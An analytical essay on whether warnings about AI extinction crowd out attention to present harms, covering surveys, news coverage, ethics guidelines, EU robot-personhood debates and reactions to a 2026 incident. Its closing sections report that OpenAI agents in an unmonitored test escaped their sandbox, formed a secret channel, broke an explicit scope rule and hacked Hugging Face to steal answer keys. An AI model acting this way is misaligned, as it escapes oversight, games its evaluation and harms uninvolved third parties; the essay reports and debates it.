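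The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
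| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven results on immediate harms are positive, though most of those are too small to tell apart from zero. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, all seven should be negative. In all groups of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

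The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, whose p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment did not repeat it. Calculations from the published figures suggest that the true effect in the third experiment probably lies between a drop of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely but a smaller one is quite possible. In the second experiment, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while in the third everyone rated all of them. Reading a full list of harms may remind people of problems the headlines had distracted them from.

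The article's title is therefore stronger than its findings. Hoes and Gilardi repeat the strong claim in their introduction and discussion, but two more cautious statements are better to quote. Their results section concludes only that there is no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

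Ratings are also an odd measure of attention, because a person can give every danger a 10 but has limited attention to divide among them. The first two experiments asked participants to rank outcomes as well, which forced them to choose. The third dropped the rankings, and the published test of distraction uses the ratings.

A bigger difficulty is that reading five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. By February 2024 everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT and several months of warnings about extinction, so comparing the groups reveals very little about the effect of that earlier coverage. Much of what critics fear also happens before readers see anything, when an editor with space for one more story picks the one about extinction over the one about hiring software. A more direct test of the critics'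 claim would send people different news for several months, then ask them an open question about what worries them about AI, or have them divide a fixed sum among the problems.

### What newspapers printed

If editors were favoring extinction risk over all other AI harms, news coverage should show it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 16,312 English-language articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, that described some negative effect of AI. An article could be counted in more than one category.

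| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These figures make it hard to believe that extinction dominated the news. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice the figure for all existential risks. The critics' best evidence is that existential risk got almost four times the coverage of environmental damage. In right-leaning outlets the figures were 9.1% and 0.7%, and in left-leaning ones 6.8% and 2.4%. But an outlet that ignores the energy use of data centres may just not be interested in environmental stories.

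A language model did most of the sorting, and about 15% of the 1,060 labels that Allaham and colleagues checked by hand were plainly wrong. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. The result also depends on the choice of categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) groups socioeconomic and environmental risks into one category, which received the most coverage.

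An average over almost three years can also hide a few months in which extinction did crowd out other subjects. Finding such a period requires knowing which subjects gained coverage as others lost it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles from around the time ChatGPT arrived, found that articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about either kind of risk. If Swedish articles about present harms such as biased police software were displaced, it was most likely by articles urging the country to invest in AI.

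Vague alarm about AI could displace discussion of both present harms and superintelligence. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more alarmed after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they were. A reader who hears only that AI is risky learns nothing about the harms of a hiring program or the risks of superintelligence.

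In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked more broadly at how people make sense of AI. They used software to identify topics in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. One Twitter topic, labelled "Existential Risk", centred on terms such as "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out", while others covered bias and lost jobs. They also conducted 57 interviews with people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and 13 people took part in both years.

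The main moral disagreement among interviewees was over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. On that question, critics of present harms and people who fear extinction are often on the same side, though they might prefer not to be. Interviewees who wanted caution talked about racial bias, environmental harm and the power of large technology companies. Those who wanted to speed AI up often regarded ethics as already settled or as somebody else's job. When people did discuss the morality of AI, they tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, seldom both.

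Anthis and colleagues conclude that greater concern about one risk does not detract from concern about others and may even amplify it. This is plausible, since someone who already sees AI as dangerous may more readily believe in another danger, and the small positive numbers in Hoes and Gilardi's results would fit. But Anthis and colleagues base this interpretation on theory and other people's studies, and they say their own method can't support strong claims about causes. Their Twitter data also stop on 20 April 2023, about six weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they don't cover the period when displacement on social media was most likely.

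One of their interviews suggests a different way the narrative could do harm. A software engineer they call Sergio said that when anyone uses "catastrophic" or similarly big words, "I switch off completely". If many people react as Sergio does, warnings about superintelligence could reduce attention to present harms without drawing attention to superintelligence itself. No survey described here measures this effect.

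### Lists of principles

Published lists of ethical principles for AI show which issues organisations prioritise. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California, give superintelligence a prominent place. Five of the 23 principles are listed under "longer-term issues". Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. Principle 23 is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

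The other 18 principles cover privacy, transparency in court decisions, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, among other things. None of the 23 mentions bias or discrimination by name, although American journalists had reported in 2016 that a program used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. This list is the critics' clearest example among the documents considered here. But the institute that coordinated it has always campaigned on existential risk. The list reflects what its supporters cared about, and they might not have written about discrimination in any case.

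Most later lists of principles focused on present concerns rather than superintelligence. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of guidelines in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Hagendorff compared 22 sets, including the Asilomar principles, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and found accountability, privacy and fairness in about four-fifths of them. He also criticised gaps such as the hidden labour of people who label data and the energy that AI consumes. Guidelines can evidently neglect present harms even when they contain little about superintelligence.

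The same process took place inside the committee that wrote the European Union's guidelines. Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the European Commission set up an independent expert group, the AI HLEG, in June 2018 to write them. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published that December, took their five principles from a project led by Floridi. He and his colleagues had merged several earlier lists, including Asilomar's, into doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability. The merger left no principle about superintelligence, which is consistent with Floridi's writing on the subject.

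The draft returned to superintelligence in its list of "critical concerns". The first four were identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens by governments, and autonomous weapons. The fifth covered potential longer-term concerns and gave three examples: machines with consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group said that all three seemed to belong to the very distant future, but it wanted to keep them in view because an unlikely event can still deserve attention if the damage would be great enough.

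The group was more specific in its footnotes. It defined a moral agent as a system that reaches its own normative judgements and acts on them. It said that no current system could do this, and warned that building one might make it harder to keep responsibility with humans. The European Parliament had already raised a related legal question in a 2017 resolution. On self-improvement, the footnotes restated the singularity narrative, including the loss of control. The group feared that a machine building ever more powerful successors might lose its human values, even if its designers had put them in carefully.

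Members of the EU high-level group reported disagreement about the whole list of concerns, but only the long-term entry carried a warning that it had been "highly controversial". The public consultation drew over 500 comments by 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final version appeared on 8 April. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) found many of the same core elements in a more streamlined framework. The final version kept the long-term concerns as a short passage calling for regular reassessment and moved the examples to a footnote, which added that many people thought them unrealistic. None of its seven requirements, which include privacy, fairness and human oversight, is about superintelligence.

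In this committee, then, present harms displaced superintelligence. That result has limited significance, because a list of principles commits nobody to spending anything. A resolution introduced in California in 2023, which LegiScan reproduces, recites all 23 Asilomar principles, including the one on recursive self-improvement, without obliging anyone to inspect a machine.

### Researchers who seldom work together

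In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at who writes papers with whom. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for words typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", or of AI ethics, and found 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety words, 2,959 matched only ethics words, and 609 matched both.

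Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. After five steps, chains of co-authors linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random.

The description of the two groups as a schism held together by a few people is partly right. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups, but the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general. A stronger objection to the idea of a schism is that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used both groups' terms. One matching word was enough to count an author as mixed, so many of them may have only a passing interest in the other field. Still, the two groups overlap more than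 the headline figure suggests.

None of this is evidence that safety research took anything away from ethics research. The two groups produced almost the same number of papers. "Safety" is also a broad label here, and it includes papers on how to stop a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, whether or not they have anything to do with superintelligence. The peer-reviewed literature on extinction itself is small. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of work on existential risk from AI, searched two large academic databases and found 233 results, including duplicates. Only 81 papers met its criteria.

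Separation between the two groups could make displacement more or less likely, depending on who funds them. If they have different employers and donors, one can grow without taking money from the other, but if they apply to the same research council, a grant to one leaves less for the other. Roytburg and Miller decline to judge the distraction argument but suggest that it helps keep the groups apart, as does the safety side's complaint that demands for justice are hard to turn into engineering. The dispute over displacement may therefore have divided researchers more than displacement itself has.

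They think the division has spread to policy. In their view, international reports on AI safety concentrate on control and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness but leaves out long-term catastrophe. This criticism is a little unfair, because their example, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, has a section on bias.

### Speeches, summits and laws

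Politicians have picked up the language of existential risk. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public and the press assess risks, notes that talk of existential risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the autumn of 2023. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the parliament.

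The speech is better evidence of what von der Leyen had been reading than of any effect on policy, though Bareis and colleagues take it as a sign that the narrative is already shaping policy decisions. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, its main law on the subject, in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Those rules stayed in the law that the EU adopted in 2024, but legislators added duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Bareis and colleagues point out that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns about extinction, chaired one of the groups drafting the code of practice for such models. The finished code asks companies to assess the risk of losing control of them. In Brussels, therefore, the narrative seems to have influenced some rules, but these were added to the law on present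 harms and did not replace it.

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, better supports the charge that talk of superintelligence displaces present harms. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects close to existential risk and one with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said in advance that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or the loss of jobs, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. This is partly reasonable, since an escaped superintelligence would threaten every country, while a biased benefits system usually affects only one. But leaving present harms to other bodies helps only if those bodies address them. Whatever the organisers intended, the two-day meeting had a fixed number of sessions, so each one spent on existential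 risk left less time for other subjects.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the largest AI models. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Few became law, but Congress had also passed little on AI before its members began talking about extinction.

California came closer to writing the narrative into law. Senate Bill 1047, which Bareis and colleagues say the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety tests for the largest models, created an oversight board and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. It referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics complained that such bills steer the debate towards speculation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In the 30 days before the veto, he signed 17 other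 bills on present harms from generative AI, covering matters such as deepfakes and the protection of workers and children, though SB 1047 got most of the publicity.

Bareis and colleagues also argue that investors close to the present administration, including Marc Andreessen, have helped to make existential risk central to American policymaking. This is hard to accept, because Andreessen opposes regulation. A government that took his advice would pass fewer laws to prevent either extinction or discrimination, so both sides of the distraction debate would lose.

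The singularity narrative could also change how lawmakers respond to present harms without pushing those harms off the agenda. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act addresses an incident that had already happened, the break-in at Hugging Face. But if legislators have the patience for only one law about the incident, a frightening picture of the machine may lead them to choose the kill switch over the duller remedies that Klonick prefers. A count of bills by topic would not show this effect.

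### Budgets and legislative time

Surveys, newspapers and ethical guidelines all suggest that present harms kept the larger share of public discussion. The summit is an exception. One likely reason is that public concern and newspaper coverage can expand, at least for a while, but the agenda of a short meeting can't. Displacement is most likely where time is fixed and a few people decide how to use it, as at a summit or in a minister's only speech on AI that year. It is also most serious there, because those people have power.

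There is little data on funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without saying over what period.

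These grants rule out a collapse in funding, at least for some of the best-known critics. They can't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. The foundations might have given more, or they might have announced the money partly because they disliked the summit's priorities. Well-known organisations are also a poor sample, since a shortage would first affect smaller ones, such as a legal charity that helps people wrongly refused benefits.

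Warnings about superintelligence can also attract investment in AI that neither side wants. Anthis and colleagues describe how a warning such as "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" may get repeated as just "superintelligence is coming", which attracts investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If a warning leads someone to start a company whose products then cause present harms, it has made those harms worse without diverting any funding from the people who study them.

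Better data on displacement exist or could be collected. Parliaments publish transcripts, so researchers could count the hours that committees have spent since 2018 on AI and discrimination, AI and work, and AI and loss of control, and then track which bills reached a vote. Government accounts could show how many people enforce discrimination and privacy law against AI systems, and how many work in the new institutes that test advanced models. The most useful records are the lists of rejected applications held by research councils and foundations. If a funder ranked a project on biased hiring software just below the cut-off in a round where it also funded work on superintelligence, that would be close to direct evidence of displacement.

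Dates alone cannot show whether talk of superintelligence displaces attention to present harms. The first famous open letter about losing control of AI appeared on 22 March 2023 and the statement on extinction on 30 May, but ChatGPT had come out only months earlier and increased interest in all AI topics. Researchers would need to compare organisations that took up extinction with similar ones that did not. Suppose twenty foundations all funded work on algorithmic bias in 2022, and ten of them added superintelligence to their programmes the next year. If spending on bias then grew by 10% at those ten and by 40% at the others, the critics would have a strong case, even if no foundation had cut its spending. They would not have one if spending grew by 40% in both groups. The foundations that added superintelligence might already have been losing interest in bias, so the comparison should start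 several years before 2023.

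## Two public disputes over whether a machine can be responsible

Two public disputes give some idea of whom people hold responsible when a machine does harm, which counts of bills and newspaper articles can't show. In 2017 the European Parliament asked whether the most advanced robots might one day have to pay for the damage they cause. In 2026 journalists, scientists and state officials argued over whether OpenAI's models had "gone rogue" when they broke into another company. Both times, critics complained that stories about machines with minds of their own had distracted from the question of human responsibility.

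### Frankenstein in a resolution

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution asking the European Commission to propose new laws, which the Parliament can't do itself. Its opening clause mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as examples of an old fantasy about building intelligent machines. A few lines later, it reports that robot sales grew by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014, and by 29% in 2014 alone. The Parliament's summary of the procedure, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

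An earlier draft contained more of the singularity narrative. A working group of the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs delivered it on 31 May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee. The draft warned that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, they might lose control of their own creation and perhaps the ability to ensure the survival of the species. The version that members adopted states that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term, and it does not mention the survival of the species.

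The Parliament kept Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, from his story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that would break either of the others. The Parliament wrote that the laws must apply to the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody can convert them into machine code. Read that way, they are ordinary demands on a manufacturer to make a product that is safe, does what the user wants and does not break easily. Asimov's plots, by contrast, depend on robots that interpret the laws for themselves. A product inspector would call the robot's behaviour in "Runaround" a design fault. It runs in circles on Mercury because a casual order exactly balances its unusually strong drive to protect itself.

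The dispute was about liability, the legal duty to pay for damage. The Parliament said existing rules work when someone can trace a robot's action to a person, such as the maker or owner, who could have foreseen and avoided it. The Parliament feared that these rules would fail once robots learned from experience and made their own decisions, because nobody could then identify who ought to pay. This is Matthias's responsibility gap in legal language. The Parliament asked the Commission to study six possible remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register. The sixth, a long-term option, was to make at least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

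### The case for paying robots' debts from robots' funds

An electronic person in this sense would not be a moral agent. It would have money or insurance behind it, and a court could order it to pay, as courts do with companies without supposing that a company feels guilty. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg politician responsible for the committee's text, *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), made this comparison herself. The comparison is the best argument for the idea. A pedestrian run over by a robot may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the sensors, the software, the training or the owner's settings, and with a fund attached to the robot, the pedestrian would not have to find out.

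Another, more ordinary reason to act was that robots were already used in medicine and the car industry. The EPP Group's *AI* (2017), a statement by the Parliament's centre-right group on the day of the vote, made this point.

But a few pages later, the resolution describes a simpler answer, strict liability. Under this rule, an injured person has to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot caused it. Nobody needs to have foreseen the damage, so it doesn't matter that the robot learns.

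The choice between strict liability and electronic personhood could make a large difference to the victim. Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and a court sets the damages at €50,000. If the manufacturer is strictly liable, the pedestrian can demand the whole sum from it. If the robot is an electronic person with €20,000 in its fund, and the pedestrian can't also sue the manufacturer, the pedestrian is €30,000 short. The Parliament saw this danger and insisted that no future law should limit compensation just because the damage came from "a non-human agent". But another of its six remedies would have limited the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund. Joanna Bryson and the law scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use robots with legal personality to avoid liability themselves.

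### An open letter

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics from 14 European countries sent the European Commission an open letter opposing "electronic person" status for robots. They denied that liability for a learning robot would be impossible to prove. They wrote that people who believed this overestimated what robots could do, misunderstood unpredictability and self-learning, and had a picture of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They did not name the announcements, but six months earlier Saudi Arabia had announced that it was granting citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

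The signatories considered three legal models. They argued that robots with the status of natural persons would hold human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay, which would conflict with the rights of people. The company model did not fit either, because human beings represent and direct a company. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would also ultimately need a human trustee, and would leave the question of liability unresolved.

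The point about companies is a reply to Delvaux, though a supporter could respond that a robot's owner might direct it much as a board directs a company. The point about human rights opposes something the Parliament had not proposed, since it wanted injured people to be compensated, not robots to have a right to wages. The charge about science fiction is only partly fair too. The idea of robot personhood came from company law, not from *Frankenstein*, but the document begins with the Golem and then uses the word "person", which invites readers to imagine a humanlike being. Most of the public argument was about the only one of the six remedies that needed that word.

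Fiction may have had more influence on the Parliament's definition of a smart robot, which required "at least a minor physical support", meaning some sort of body. The monster, the Golem and Čapek's workers all had bodies. The definition excludes a program that scores loan applications, although such programs had probably affected more Europeans by 2017 than any walking machine had.

### The British principles

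A British group had already tried to write rules for robots without treating them as persons. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's robotics research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities held a workshop that produced five principles of robotics. Bryson took part. In the second principle, the group wrote that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. The other principles treat robots as tools and as products that must be safe. Nobody should design robots mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. Designers should not use a robot's appearance to exploit vulnerable users, and people should always be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

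The group disliked Asimov's laws because they tell robots how to behave, as if robots were people. It thought the law should apply to the people who design and use robots. For the last principle, it suggested something like car registration, so that anyone could look up who is responsible for a particular robot.

The European Parliament partly agreed with the British group. In a voluntary code attached to the resolution, it asked research funders to consider "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", which is almost the British wording. It also suggested that the longer someone trains a robot, the greater that trainer's responsibility should be. But it wrote that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage", a reservation the British group did not include. The British group was writing about the robots of its day and did not have to say what would happen if robots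 became very different, whereas the Parliament was writing partly about future robots.

European law has since moved towards the British view. The Commission left electronic persons out of its AI strategy of April 2018. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed found the status unnecessary, because courts can attribute harm to existing people and organisations. The Parliament itself dropped the idea in October 2020, stating in a new resolution on liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

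In 2024 the EU adopted a new directive on defective products, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, which directly counters the argument that learning machines leave nobody to blame. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property but not purely financial losses. In Matthias's examples, it would therefore help the child hit by the toy dog, if a court found the dog defective, but not the executive whose lift never came.

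### "On its own"

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the test answers.

The headlines described the AI as acting on its own. ABC News ran an Associated Press story from the day of the announcement as *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026), and NPR followed two days later with *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Hugging Face, the victim, had said it suspected an autonomous AI agent before OpenAI came forward, though some critics treat this account as OpenAI's excuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" and said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

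Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that such language makes OpenAI look less at fault. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, adding that the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the incident is about OpenAI's lack of responsibility. She thinks talk of autonomy lets the company escape blame while presenting its models as extremely powerful, which is also Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype.

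The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio names more of the human decisions in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. OpenAI turned off the models' safety mechanisms and did not monitor the test. It also gave them puzzles that may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and no way to quit. Salvaggio argues that when people forget these decisions, they blame a "system from nowhere", a machine without makers. This is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness. Salvaggio also objects to portraying the agents as a crowd of conspirators, because he says the 1,200 agents in the reports were one model run 1,200 times.

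Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, took the other side in the same NPR report. He said that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent "did this hack all by itself", with the most autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking. But he also likened the test to putting a student in a room, telling them to do bad things, locking the door and leaving for the weekend. That comparison does little to help OpenAI, because a school would want to question the student but would probably start with whoever locked the door.

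Part of the disagreement is over the word "rogue", which people used in at least three senses:

- **Behaviour far outside what the makers intended.** Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits in this sense.
- **Malicious goals of the machine's own.** Hobbhahn did not mean this. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the model had not gone rogue "in the sci-fi sense".
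- **Escape from the company's servers, followed by action to evade human control.** Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, reserves the term for this, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He classes what happened in July as misbehaviour.

Hobbhahn, Buckley and Hammond could therefore disagree about the headline even if they agreed about everything the models did. A reader who knows the word from *The Terminator* will probably think of the second sense, which has the least evidence.

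### Three "civilizations"

In August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident that spread widely online. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he described three successive "civilizations" of agents that rose and fell, and called two important agents Philip and Alexander, like the kings of Macedon.

The economist Christian Catalini replied that such language directs attention to the wrong problem. He wrote that the model did not want to escape and the agents did not want to sacrifice themselves. He blamed the race between AI laboratories, in which anything that slows a company down, including security, goes against its strongest incentive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought Patel's story could distract people from OpenAI's "lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols". He also feared that some readers would decide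 the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights, as the signatories of the 2018 letter had feared people would decide about robots. In Fortune (2026), he said that phrases like "going rogue" make AI even harder to control.

Patel defended himself in an addendum. He wrote that more than a thousand agents had formed a secret channel, organised hierarchies and pursued shared goals, and that nobody could make sense of this without words for intention and cooperation. The agents themselves had used the word "collective". The Belgian mathematician Ann Dooms says, in an article that VUB translated, that OpenAI encouraged the metaphor.

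Patel is right that words for goals are useful. "The agents coordinated to get the answers" is shorter than any description of the code, and helps a reader guess what they might do next. "Sacrificed themselves" adds the claim that each agent had something to lose, which nobody can establish from a transcript and which doesn't help a reader predict the agents' behaviour. Even the Gizmodo reporter, who insists that the bots are as unconscious as a lamp, admits to having written about their "groupthink" and "altruism".

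In September, the Associated Press warned that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and advised reporters to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) passed on this advice a month later. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, adds a story about a young relative who got onto a hotel's wireless network by knowing how the passwords work. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The comparison is odd in a column about machines that can't act for themselves, because children do act on their own and want things, even though the adults who bring them to a hotel are still responsible for the bill.

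The agency did not drop the phrase entirely. In a November Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) still wrote that the system hacked another company "on its own". But the sentence is about a lawsuit against OpenAI, so a reader could hardly miss that the state blames OpenAI.

### Whether the critics miss the problem

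Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* for its authors and publishes Astral Codex Ten, thinks people who deny that a misaligned AI went rogue are missing the point. He first lists mitigating factors, including the missing guardrails and the possibility that OpenAI botched the test environment, and grants that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told. "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" he writes. The machine in the paperclip story also does as it is told, and kills everyone. On this view, people who say that the models merely followed their prompt are describing the danger itself.

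In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander partly takes back his earlier concession. The test instructions required the models to solve each puzzle by "the intended method", so in that sense they disobeyed. But they also did exactly what their training had rewarded, which he calls the whole problem.

Salvaggio's essay supports him here, despite its title. It reproduces a line from METR's report on the incident. In that line, an agent describes the next step as "outside intended scope", then says that the task is impossible, that peers are doing it, and that "we should continue". Salvaggio regards such text as word prediction that training has steered towards success. Even if he is right, the predicted text included the rule, and the agent broke it anyway. Cools's statement that the system followed its instructions no longer looks right, though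 it came in July, before this evidence was public.

Others warn against concluding too much. Alexander quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who suspected that OpenAI had never given some of these models any alignment training. If so, the incident doesn't show that such training fails. Olle Häggström draws a larger lesson in *Going rogue*, where he calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts most of what both sides say. He describes a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but he also thinks that today's models behave like genies, which grant a wish in a way the person never wanted. That seems the most sensible reading, and it doesn't require choosing between a bad machine and a careless company.

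### What officials demanded, and from whom

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her counterparts in fourteen other states, from Alabama to Utah, wrote to Sam Altman about "OpenAI's unprecedented and alarming misconduct". No official sent a demand to the models. The attorneys general used verbs that Navaroli would have rejected, writing that the agent escaped, went on a hacking intrusion and tried to steal an answer key so that it could cheat. But they nearly always called it "OpenAI's agent", and they wrote that OpenAI "unleashed" it.

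The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, not punish whistleblowers, and stop internal tests of this kind until it shows that it can run them responsibly. The records cover eleven categories, including earlier intrusions, safety procedures, complaints about safeguards, and every employee who was involved or knew. The attorneys general argued that the company had been "on notice", citing news reports of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected and of employees who struggled to keep up with the data. Their argument addresses the condition that gave Matthias the most trouble, because a company that has been warned can't easily claim that nobody could have known.

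The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his own at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

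*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also calls the company a public nuisance, a term for conduct that endangers the public. He wants the court to order changes, the return of money people lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. OpenAI says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled yet.

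The choice of law matters because the crime of hacking fits the case badly. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if the offender does it knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to attack Hugging Face, and no court can convict a model, so there may be a real responsibility gap for that offence. Bonta avoids the gap by asking what people at OpenAI knew about its models before the test.

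### Calling a system misaligned and suing its maker

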